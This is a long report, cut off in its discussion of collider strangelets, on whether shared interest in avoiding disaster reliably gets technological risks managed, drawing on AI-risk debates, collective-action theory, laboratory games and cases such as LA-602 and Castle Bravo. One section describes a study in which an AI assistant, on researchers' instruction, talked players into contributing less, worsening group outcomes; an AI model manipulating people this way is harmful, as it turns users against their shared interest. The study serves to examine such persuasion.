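# Whether past technologies justify confidence that the common good will get risks calculated and mitigated

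## The claim that a shared interest in safety will be enough

Technologies that benefit most people can also injure many of them. A reactor can melt down, and a fuel additive can poison the air of every city where people drive. Some people expect societies to deal with the largest of these dangers, because almost nobody gains from a catastrophe and the people in charge would suffer along with everyone else. In this report, the confidence claim is the view that a shared interest in avoiding disaster will by itself lead people to calculate risks and mitigate them. Mitigating a risk means lowering either the probability of a harm (better brakes) or its size (seat belts).

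Avoiding a large technological harm is a common good because it benefits nearly everyone. It is usually also what economists call a public good, because nobody can exclude others from the benefit and one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. People can therefore free ride, enjoying the benefit while leaving others to provide it, so a shared interest in safety does not obviously produce safety.

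If a shared interest in safety is enough to get risks calculated and mitigated, a person who devotes a career to one danger is mostly doing work that others would have done anyway, but if it isn't, a danger may go unattended while everyone assumes that somebody is dealing with it. The most explicit claims that a shared interest is enough come from the debate about artificial intelligence, where both optimists and pessimists have cited earlier technologies as evidence.

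### The "argument for hope"

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI more capable than people, asked whether the world's "elites" would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without special efforts from those already worried about it. By elites he meant the most influential decision-makers in government and business. To help the inquiry along he wrote out an argument for answering yes:

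1. If visible signals come before human-level AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals probably will come first.
3. If elites take safety measures, things will go fine.

Muehlhauser supported the first premise by pointing to the effective measures people had taken against asteroid risk and the large sums they were spending on climate change. He added that selfishness favours safety more for AI than for climate change, where the people who cause the damage may escape most of it. For the second premise, he observed that progress in fields such as vision, speech and games had mostly been smooth, and that new ideas often need years of tinkering before they work. The third premise had the least support. He argued that leaders can find the best experts by simple rules of thumb such as Nobel prizes, that early AI systems might help solve the safety problems of later ones,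 and that arms races are not insurmountable.

Muehlhauser credited the argument's structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, who he said did not necessarily endorse the details. Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument himself, and noted that it was not deductively valid as it stood. One reason is that two things can each be likely without being likely together. If visible signals appear 70% of the time and elites respond to 70% of them, both happen only 49% of the time.

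Muehlhauser's own three doubts match the three premises. He thought that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, that there was a more than 10% chance that no visible signals would precede AI, and that the safety measures elites did take would probably fall short. In *Elites and AI*, a companion piece that collects other people's opinions, he answered the original question "probably not" but said it deserved more investigation.

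### People who expect safety by default

Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, gives the simplest version of the shared-interest argument in that collection. She was answering a philosopher who had compared AI with nuclear weapons, which emerged in wartime. She replied that if Germany had built the bomb first and conquered the world, somebody would have profited. But if AI kills everyone, she said, "there's nobody who profits", so people have a strong incentive to solve the problem together.

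Jonah Sinick, who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a broader case in the comments on Muehlhauser's question. He was surprised by how well people had averted bad outcomes, since the world held more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and countries had used only two in war. He argued that a global catastrophe would also hurt people who care nothing for the distant future, so they too would work to prevent it. He thought that powerful people tend to be the most rational and will become more so, that information about dangers spreads more widely with time, and that each new technology will get more checking than the last. Several readers disputed the point about the powerful, and one objected that a civilisation that almost destroys itself has not shown much skill at survival.

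Sinick argued only that people would handle the danger about as well as people can, and the danger could still be very large. But if people do that by default, extra effort by anyone else will change little, which was Sinick's practical point.

A later group of optimists relied less on the good sense of elites and more on trial and error. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) summarises conversations with five researchers who were relatively hopeful about AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was hopeful mainly because he thought problems would probably get fixed as they came up. He argued that if AI improves gradually, systems will fail in small ways before they can fail in fatal ones, and developers will learn from the small failures. He estimated a chance of about 90% that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without additional work by people focused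 on the long-term future. Muehlhauser quotes a similar, earlier argument from economics by Paul Christiano, another of the five, that the worse the available means of controlling AI systems are, the stronger the commercial incentive to improve them.

Even within this group, confidence had limits. Adam Gleave expected AI researchers to try to solve safety problems, but he told Bergal that the field seemed almost obsessed with flashy results, and he doubted that it would put much work into reliability until there was strong outside or commercial pressure. Shah said that historical case studies of how people had dealt with new technologies could change his mind, which means that part of the optimistic case can be tested against the historical record.

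The technology analyst David Moschella appealed to history in *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, published in 2023 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. He wrote that avoiding accidental or escalating conflict with autonomous weapons is "in everyone's interest", and hoped that states would set up hotlines as the nuclear powers have. He thought the best model for AI was climate change, where decades of warnings and summits were followed by gradual adjustment. He meant this comparison to be reassuring, but a reader who thinks the response to climate change has been too slow will draw the opposite lesson.

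Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the best-known appeal to history in July 2023. In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, he wrote that the best reason to believe people can manage these risks is "that we have done it before". *Why Bill Gates Isn’t Too Worried About the Risks of AI* (Henshall, 2023) lists some of his precedents: people learned to distrust email scams, states coordinated to prevent arms races, and new technologies created jobs as well as destroying them. Gates discussed only risks that were already present or soon would be. He wrote that history shows it is "possible" to solve such problems (CNN, 2023), which is a much weaker claim than that people will solve them.

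Three years later Gates had changed his mind. He said in an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) that the current course carried "a very high chance of a net negative outcome", and he now held that the analogy with earlier technological revolutions fails. He also told the New York Times, in an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), that people who understand the technology are very worried in private, and that executives discourage one another from saying so because it would hurt their fundraising. He thought companies were responding to market incentives that might conflict with what is best for society. This is one man's report of private conversations, but if it is accurate, people in the industry are continuing on the same course even though they know they share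 an interest in safety.

The economist James Miller had given a reason to expect that pattern, in a passage that Muehlhauser used against the optimists. Even if two countries would both be safer if both developed AI slowly, each may still hurry, because the first to succeed would gain control over everything and a country that slowed down alone would let its rival win. Miller thought private investors had a similar motive. He compared them to a gambler at a racetrack who learns that the world will end if a certain long shot loses. The gambler should bet everything on that horse, since the lost money won't matter if the horse loses.

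Shah, by contrast, argued that self-interest favors caution in a race, because going a little faster gives each racer a little more power but also adds a little more risk of extinction, which is a bad trade. Miller and Shah both assume self-interested competitors but differ over the size of the prize. Shah said he would worry more if speed could bring a decisive advantage, or if people disagreed about whether the danger was real. A common interest in avoiding disaster therefore justifies confidence only if the private gain from running the risk is small and the people running it believe in the danger.

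### Five steps from danger to safety

"People will deal with it" covers several different achievements, and a society can manage some of them and fail at the rest. For the confidence claim to hold in a given case:

1. Somebody has to notice the risk.
2. Somebody has to calculate it correctly, at least to within the accuracy that the decision requires.
3. The people whose cooperation matters have to agree on what to do.
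4. They have to act in time.
5. They, or their successors, have to keep the risk under control for as long as it lasts.

Historians can often date the first step. An early warning is credible published evidence of a hazard, available before most of the harm is done. A false negative is a real hazard that authorities left unregulated despite an early warning. A false positive is a supposed hazard that authorities regulated and that later evidence showed did not exist. A real hazard that did no damage after it was regulated is neither, although it can be mistaken for a false positive.

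After arguing for optimism, Sinick looked into past cases at MIRI's request and found one that counts against it. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) reports the case, the financial crisis of 2008. The crisis hurt a very wide range of people, apparently including many of those in power, so it comes closer to testing shared interest than climate change does. Brooksley Born, then a senior American financial regulator, had warned about excessive leverage, but on Sinick's reading more powerful officials ignored her because they were overconfident and neglected unlikely but extreme losses. Some of the dangers were no agency's responsibility. So someone had noticed the risk, but the more powerful officials miscalculated it, and agreement and action never followed. Sinick called this "a small but significant challenge" to the optimistic view. His account rests on a shallow investigation,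 mainly his reading of one book about the crisis, and MIRI drew no confident conclusions from it.

The claim demands a lot, because a society can be good at each of the five steps and still usually fail to complete all of them. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier steps have succeeded, all five succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 80% per step, the figure is 33%.

These figures assume that a hazard that has passed one step is no more likely than any other to pass the next. In practice the steps are probably correlated. Sinick noticed that people who think a danger is large will deal with it themselves if nobody else does, while people who think it is small will agree that someone should act but leave it to someone else. An error in calculating the risk therefore undermines agreement and action too. In the extreme case, where one cause decides all five steps, the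 chain succeeds as often as any single step, 90% or 80% of the time.

On average, this supports the confidence claim, but the failures are concentrated among hard hazards. Suppose half of all hazards are easy, with every step always succeeding, and half are hard, with each step succeeding 80% of the time. Each step still succeeds 90% of the time overall, and the chain now succeeds for about 66% of hazards instead of 59%. But it succeeds for only 33% of hard hazards, and we can't estimate that rate from a long list of easy successes.

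Steps can also work against each other. A careful calculation that takes ten years may finish too late for action to help. If every failure affected a different hazard, five steps that each succeed for 90% of hazards would together succeed for only 50%.

Second chances raise the odds of success, and Shah and Christiano were counting on them. If a society gets two independent tries at each step, a step's chance of success rises from 80% to 96%, and the chance that the whole chain succeeds rises from 33% to 82%.

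| Success rate of each step | Independent steps | Steps that succeed or fail together | Independent steps, two tries at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 90% | 95% |
| 80% | 33% | 80% | 82% |

The last column depends on the first failure being survivable and on people learning from it rather than patching over it. Much of the disagreement between Muehlhauser and the later optimists is about whether the largest dangers allow a second try.

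These percentages are only illustrative. The choice of five steps is also arbitrary, and splitting the chain into ten steps at 90% each would lower the result to 35% even though the risk itself had not changed. A failure at one step doesn't always lead to disaster, because the hazard may be milder than people feared or they may be lucky.

### What counts as success

A good outcome alone proves little, because it may be due to luck. The cartoonist Scott Adams has proposed a law that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. His examples include mass starvation, running out of oil and nuclear war. Critics on the forum where Muehlhauser had posed his question asked how many of these disasters had really been coming. One added that the Cold War ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly collapsed, which is hardly an example of people foreseeing a disaster and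 avoiding it.

A stricter test has three parts: people avoided a major harm, what they gave up was in proportion to that harm, and both are judged against the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the action. The third part is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe the counterfactual, but the first two depend on it. Banning a harmless substance avoids no harm, even if people give up little, and a measure introduced after most of the victims have fallen ill can be credited only with the illness it still prevented.

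A case that passes this test shows that people managed the risk, but not that they did so without special effort, which the confidence claim also requires. Special effort here means work on a danger by people who started before profit, legal liability or their ordinary job duties required it, or who continued when those pressures discouraged it. Muehlhauser's question and Shah's 90% rely on roughly the same distinction. Both treat what companies, governments and ordinary researchers would do anyway as the default, and exclude the additional work of people motivated by the prospect of catastrophe.

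A defender of the claim can reply that such people are part of society too, and that someone like them always comes forward. That may be true, but the claim then becomes a prediction about how reliably they come forward and how often they succeed, and it no longer gives any of them a reason not to act.

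## Theory and laboratory experiments on groups facing a shared danger

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested members of a large group usually won't act on an interest they share, because each member bears the full burden of their own contribution but receives only a small part of the benefit. Many earlier writers had assumed that groups would act on shared interests much as individuals act on their own.

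### Why nobody pays for what everyone wants

Suppose ten companies each run one plant of the same dangerous type. Any company can spend €3 million on a safety study that all ten can use, and each study saves every company €1 million in expected accident losses. A study therefore costs €3 million and saves the ten companies €10 million in total.

| Other companies that pay | Net gain to a company that pays | Net gain to a company that doesn't |
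|---|---|---|
| 9 | €7 million | €9 million |
| 4 | €2 million | €4 million |
| 0 | −€2 million | €0 |

Each company is €2 million better off if it doesn't pay, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, nobody pays, and each misses a gain of €7 million. This can happen even if all ten agree on every number in the table. Anna Salamon's argument leaves out that each company profits from leaving prevention to the others, even though nobody profits from the accident.

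Olson allowed for exceptions. If one company owned four of the ten plants, a study would save it €4 million, so it would pay for the study itself and the smaller companies would benefit without paying. Small groups also do better, partly because each member's share of the benefit is larger. Large groups can succeed if they attach a reward or penalty to each member's own conduct, as a state does when it collects taxes.

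The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), added that the outcome depends on how individual efforts combine to produce the public good. Sometimes one country's effort is enough, as when deflecting an asteroid protects everyone, and a large country may find that worth paying for alone. Other goods depend on the weakest link. Smallpox could have spread again from the last country where it circulated, so eradication required success everywhere. Each country then has a good reason to do its part if it expects the others to do theirs, but one weak government can undo the work. If each of ten countries independently has a 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%.

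A third group of goods, including a stable climate, depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. These goods come closest to Olson's problem, since each contribution helps a little but no single one seems to matter much.

The claim that concern for the common good will get risks calculated and mitigated is most plausible for dangers that one powerful actor can remove alone. Many technological dangers are different because any one of several actors can cause the harm. If any one of ten laboratories could release a dangerous organism, public safety would depend on the least careful laboratory.

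### Groups that govern themselves

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, collected evidence that people often escape this trap. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she studied shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. One person's use of these resources leaves less for the others, so they are not pure public goods, but they create the same temptation to take the benefit and leave the restraint to someone else.

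In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred any villager from sending more cows to the common pasture in summer than he could feed over the winter. A local official fined people who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for offenders. Ostrom also described Spanish irrigation communities that had shared scarce water for centuries, as well as failures such as Turkish fisheries where rival groups of fishermen could not agree on limits.

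She found that the lasting institutions had most of these features:

- clear limits on who may use the resource and how much of it there is;
- rules that suit local conditions and share costs roughly in line with benefits;
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people who live under them;
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users;
- penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences;
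- cheap and quick ways to settle disputes;
- outside governments that respect the users' right to organise;
- for large systems, small units of organisation inside bigger ones.

Ostrom's cases show that groups facing a shared loss can protect themselves without a ruler or private owners. They give less support to the view that a shared interest is enough by itself. The villagers of Törbel shared an interest in their pasture, but they also had a quota, an inspector and fines. They could count the cows and see the state of the grass every year. Few people who run a new technology can see so directly how close they are to disaster.

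The last feature on her list has had some laboratory testing. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* describes a game in which nine players try to avert a common loss, either as one group or as three subgroups of three. The results favoured Ostrom's "polycentric" approach, in which many decision-making bodies work on a problem at different levels.

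### Well-meaning actors who go too far

The work discussed so far assumes that people put their own interests first. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that a group can also go wrong when every member cares only about the common good.

Suppose ten laboratories can each release a modified organism into the wild, and a release would do more harm than good. Each laboratory assesses the risk independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. In general, with *N* actors who each err with probability *p*, the chance that someone acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The most optimistic member decides what happens, even though the group's average opinion may be sensible, a problem Bostrom and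 his colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

One historical example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have carried out. The landowner Thomas Austin did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 65% figure assumes that the errors are independent. Ten laboratories that read the same studies and use the same methods will tend to make the same mistakes, and if they always reached the same conclusion, the risk would fall back to 10%. Real groups probably lie between these two cases. More actors still mean more risk, unless their judgments always agree.

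The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a step. If a safety treaty needs ten ratifications, and each government has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one refuses. Bostrom and colleagues point to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may reflect an honest mistake about what would be best for everyone.

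One remedy is for the actors to share evidence before any of them acts. Another is for each actor to consider what it would mean if nobody else thought the step worthwhile, and to demand stronger evidence accordingly. In one version of the model, a lone actor should proceed whenever the estimated value of a step is above zero, but each of four actors should wait until the estimate is one standard deviation above zero.

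An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist's Curse*, also suggests that actors keep their own opinions but leave the decision to existing institutions. Its example is a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for dangerous information after two published studies raised fears about biological weapons. People have to set up all of these remedies, and most work only if the actors realise what kind of situation they are in.

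An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted without general consent have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly favour their principle. The objection matters for safety as well as for progress, because a strong norm of conformity could stop a reckless laboratory but could also silence a whistleblower whose early warning goes against the judgment of most colleagues. The curse is most dangerous when one actor's mistake is irreversible, and a mistaken warning usually is not.

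### Paying to avoid a loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game to test whether people contribute when everyone stands to lose. Other researchers have since repeated it many times. Six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players take home whatever they have kept. Otherwise, they lose all that money with a probability they know from the start. The researchers set this probability at 90%, 50% or 10% and ran ten groups at each level. They spent the money in the account on a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so contributors never got it back.

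A fair share is €20 per player, or €2 a round.

| Probability of loss if the group misses the target | Average earnings if all pay €20 | Average earnings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At 10% risk, a group that ignored the danger could expect to earn €16 more per player than one that paid to remove it, so the failures at that level are not evidence of bad judgment. However, people who accept a 10% chance of losing €40 might feel very differently about a 10% chance of dying.

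The result at 90% is more troubling for the confidence claim. Each player earns five times as much if the group succeeds, and a free rider ends up with less money once the others have settled on fair shares. If five players give €20 each and the sixth gives nothing, the account stops at €100, and the sixth player can expect to keep only €4. Half of the groups still failed, though most of them narrowly. Coordination is difficult because a group can reach €120 in countless ways. A player who hopes that somebody else will give more may wait, and since six players can add at most €24 in a round, a group that waits too long can't recover.

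Later experiments at the same 90% risk had better results. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, ran the game in Brussels without mentioning climate, and 8 of 12 groups succeeded. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2017), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, ran it in the week after the Paris climate summit, and every group succeeded. The players gave more than the fair share in the early rounds and stopped once the target was safe. Better knowledge of climate change does not seem to explain their success, because 91% of them failed basic questions about it.

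Success rates in nearly the same game were 50%, 67% and 100%, so the original figure can't be treated as a fixed fact about human nature. The experiments consistently show, however, that many groups of strangers can cooperate when the danger is obvious and nearly certain.

Although players respond to the size of the risk, calculating it better does not necessarily make groups safer. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, using a mathematical model without human players. Some simulated agents paid to learn the risk and contributed only if it exceeded a level they would tolerate. These agents made groups more successful when that level was low. When it was high, groups did worse than they would have without them, because the agents often learned the risk and accepted it without contributing.

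### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Everyone in Milinski's game knows that €120 is enough. Barrett showed in theory why this knowledge matters so much. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, he argued that countries can sustain an agreement to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold when the net benefit of avoiding it is very high. They need no court to punish cheating, because the threat of catastrophe deters it.

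Suppose ten players can each buy units of safety at €1 per unit, and a catastrophe would cost each of them €30. They know that preventing it takes 100 units, and each agrees to buy ten. A player who backs out would save €10 but lose €30, so nobody backs out.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150 units. Within that range, each unit lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 30 cents to the player who buys it (1% of €30) and €3 to the whole group. A unit costs €1, so a selfish player won't buy it. The group therefore faces Olson's problem again, even though buying all 150 units would cost each player €15 and avoid a loss of €30.

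Uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe reduces cooperation much less. If the loss might be €20 or €40 instead of €30, but 100 units will certainly prevent it, a player who backs out still loses more than he saves.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found the same pattern in the laboratory. When groups knew where the threshold was, they were almost certain to avoid it, and uncertainty about the impact of crossing it made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where it was. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports similar results. All groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, and groups did worst when they did not know even the probabilities of its possible values. Groups did better if their members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden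 fairly.

A little uncertainty about the threshold need not prevent a group from avoiding it. In the example above, if the threshold lies between 90 and 110 units, each unit lowers the risk by five percentage points. That is worth €1.50 to the buyer, so buying is worthwhile as long as the others do their part. If the range is 30 units wide, a unit is worth exactly what it costs, and in any wider range it is worth less. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted and tested for such a dividing line. Groups with less uncertainty than this often avoided the threshold, while groups with more nearly always crossed it.

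These results weaken the case for confidence about new technologies, where experts may agree that a danger exists without knowing how much caution will prevent it. They also suggest that research can change behaviour, but only if it reduces this uncertainty enough. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that players who face an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than players who face none, though less than players who know where the threshold is.

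People may also be unsure how much time they have. Fernández Domingos and her co-authors compared Milinski's fixed ten rounds with two versions in which a die decided when the game ended. Both versions still averaged ten rounds, but one could end after round 8 and the other after round 6.

| Earliest possible end | Groups that reached the target | Players in successful groups who gave exactly the fair share |
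|---|---|---|
| Round 10 (fixed) | 8 of 12 | 44% |
| Round 8 | 9 of 14 | 31% |
| Round 6 | 7 of 15 | 19% |

Players who did not know the deadline contributed earlier. Successful groups with an uncertain deadline reached the target by about round 8, whereas groups with a fixed deadline reached it only at the end. But uncertainty also made contributions more unequal, with more players giving either too much or too little. In the successful groups with an uncertain deadline, players tended to give more after the others had given more.

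The differences in success were not statistically significant, but with 41 groups the experiment could have detected only a very large effect, so the fall from 67% to 47% may or may not be real. The experiment does show fairly clearly that an unknown deadline need not make people complacent. Players seem to have hurried because the game might end early.

### Unequal players, talk and persuasion

Vicens and colleagues gave some of their groups unequal starting sums, from €20 to €60. These groups all reached the target too, but the poorest players gave about 71% of their money and the richest about 47%. Two-thirds of all participants agreed that people with more should pay more, yet in the unequal groups those who agreed most firmly gave less than the others. In an earlier experiment that Vicens and colleagues review, however, inequality made success less likely, although groups recovered when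 players could announce what they intended to give.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* confirms that talking helps. Players who could tell one another how they felt about the game did better, even in culturally mixed groups. The messages made cooperative players more willing to carry on after the group had fallen behind, but did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

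In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI assistant could persuade people to change how much they contributed to avoid a shared loss. They recruited 1,283 people online to play five rounds in groups of about five. In every round each player received ten tokens, and the group had to contribute an average of six per player. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone would lose their remaining tokens from that round. Some players made a first choice, chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and could then revise it. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for giving either more or less, and in some groups it adapted its arguments to the player's answers on a test of selfishness.

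| Condition | Rounds in which the group reached the target (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| No message | 3.75 |
| Fixed message urging contributions | 3.76 |
| Cooperative AI, general arguments | 4.29 |
| Cooperative AI, arguments adapted to the player | 4.20 |
| Selfish AI, general arguments | 2.54 |
| Selfish AI, arguments adapted to the player | 2.04 |

The cooperative assistant helped mainly in the first few rounds. The selfish assistant did more damage, which lasted throughout the game. Møller and colleagues warn that persuasive AI may entrench selfishness more easily than cooperation.

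Part of this gap may come from the experiment's design. The selfish assistant typically asked players to give two or three tokens fewer, while the cooperative one asked for only about one more. Groups without an assistant already succeeded in 75% of rounds, so success could fall further than it could rise. Still, the experiment gives a reason for caution about assuming that the common good will get risks mitigated. The players had the same shared interest in every condition, yet a short conversation with the selfish assistant lowered success to about two rounds in five.

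### From players to states and firms

The designers of these games have already carried out two of the five steps from danger to safety. The instructions describe the risk, so players don't have to notice it, and they usually don't have to calculate it either. They also can't doubt the experts or suspect that a rival has invented the danger, and they don't have to keep a risk under control for decades. A high success rate in the laboratory is therefore some evidence that people can agree and act, but almost none that they would have seen the danger in time.

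The stakes are small, and the players are mostly spending money the researchers have just given them. In Milinski's game nobody can lose their own money, and in the AI experiment a player could earn at most 50 cents a round. Larger stakes might make people more careful to avoid the loss, but they would also make each contribution harder to make, so it isn't clear which way the results would change.

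Games among strangers may make cooperation look harder than it is. Players usually can't talk, sign contracts or punish anyone, and they never meet again after the hour-long session. Governments can negotiate for years, inspect one another and restrict trade with a country that cheats. The villages Ostrom studied show how much such tools can achieve.

The standard collective-risk game leaves out competition. A player who keeps his money takes nothing from the others unless the group fails. But a company that spends heavily on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state in an arms race may fear its rival more than the shared danger. Most collective-risk experiments can't settle the disagreement between James Miller and Rohin Shah about races, because players get no prize for being first.

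For these reasons, it would be a mistake to conclude from the percentages that half of all groups of states would avoid a disaster that is 90% certain. Comparisons between versions of a game are more useful. The players' incentives clearly explain the finding that an uncertain threshold undermines cooperation, and a government or a company would have similar incentives.

States and firms also differ from individual players in acting through representatives. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* tested this with 630 students from five German universities. Some played for themselves in groups of 6 or 18, while others elected representatives to play for them and could vote them out between games. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who gave little throughout. Fairer players then made up almost all of the shortfall rather than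 let the group fail. Everyone gained from this, but the selfish representatives and their voters gained most. If governments behave the same way, countries may avoid a shared danger, but only as long as the fairest of them are willing and able to make up the shortfall left by the rest.

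## Calculating the risk of catastrophe before an experiment

Scientists who plan a new kind of experiment have to notice the danger and calculate it themselves, unlike players in a laboratory game. A few have had to ask whether their work might end the world. Nobody could profit from that result or escape it, so if a shared interest in safety is ever enough to get a risk calculated and mitigated, it should be enough in these cases.

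### Setting fire to the air

From 1942, some of the Manhattan Project physicists designing the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If the bomb made a pocket of air hot enough for this to happen, the energy released might heat the surrounding air until it reacted too, and the reaction could spread around the planet.

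The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against this in a 1946 report, LA-602. The fire can spread only if hot air gains energy from nuclear reactions faster than it loses energy, so they compared the two rates. Most of the loss is radiation that electrons give off as they fly past nuclei, which escapes because air is so transparent to it.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so Konopinski and his co-authors deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed, for example, that nuclei react whenever they collide at high energy. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. Their one worry was that the margin shrank as the air got hotter, up to temperatures of more than 100 billion degrees. But reaching such temperatures would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than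 any then under consideration. Even with such a bomb, light leaving the fireball would bounce off hot electrons and carry away extra energy, which would stop the reaction.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nuclear reaction to spread through the atmosphere. It added that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, so further work was highly desirable. The first bomb test had already taken place in July 1945, after less formal calculations had satisfied the project's scientists.

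In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had led the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory. In her account, which AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes, Compton said he would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, denied this in 1976: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

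The physicist Adrian Kent looked into the contradiction in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He points out that LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and no results from which to derive one. Kent reached Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head". But Compton lived for three years after the interview appeared and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected it. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure, and that he regarded a risk of about three in a million as the most he could accept in a war against Nazi Germany.

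One way to judge such a limit is to multiply the probability by the number of people who would die. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Compton's limit amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. That limit is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same interview, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending humanity.

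### An overlooked reaction and a leaky quarantine

Exaggerating every known reaction protects against underestimating one of them, but not against leaving one out. Eight years after LA-602, bomb designers at the same laboratory left out a reaction when predicting the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test the United States carried out in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts that they predicted an explosion equivalent to 4–8 million tonnes of TNT and got 15 million. Much of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which they had not expected to contribute, but fast neutrons broke it apart and produced extra fusion fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

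The designers of Castle Bravo understood the physics, had good reason to be careful and still missed the reaction that supplied most of the energy. Konopinski and his co-authors had searched more widely, considering, for instance, hydrogen in steam from the oceans and reactions set off by the products of earlier ones. But Castle Bravo shows that such a search can miss an important reaction even in a field where calculation usually works well.

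Before the first Moon landing, nobody could calculate the chance that astronauts would bring home a harmful microbe, because nobody had examined a piece of the Moon. NASA thought this unlikely but took precautions. It isolated the crews of Apollo 11, 12 and 14 until three weeks after they left the Moon, and its staff handled the rocks in sealed cabinets in Houston. But when Apollo 11 came down in the Pacific in July 1969, a recovery swimmer opened the hatch at sea to hand in protective suits, so microbes in the cabin could have escaped. Gloves and seals on the cabinets also failed, and exposed workers had to join the quarantine.

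The samples contained no life, and NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14. Nobody could have known in 1969 that the hazard was not real. People were safe because the Moon is sterile, and the precautions might well have failed if it had harbored life.

### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

In March 1999 Scientific American published an article about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Worried readers wrote in, and in July the magazine printed a letter asking whether the collisions might create black holes that would swallow the Earth. In his reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea but mentioned another possible product, a strangelet. Alarming newspaper stories followed, and Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists,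 including Wilczek, to review the danger.

Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of particle, up quarks and down quarks. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks. Nobody has ever found one. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, explained that a catastrophe would require four things to be true:

- strange matter is stable in large amounts;
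- very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm;
- the collider can produce such a lump;
- the most stable form has a negative electric charge.

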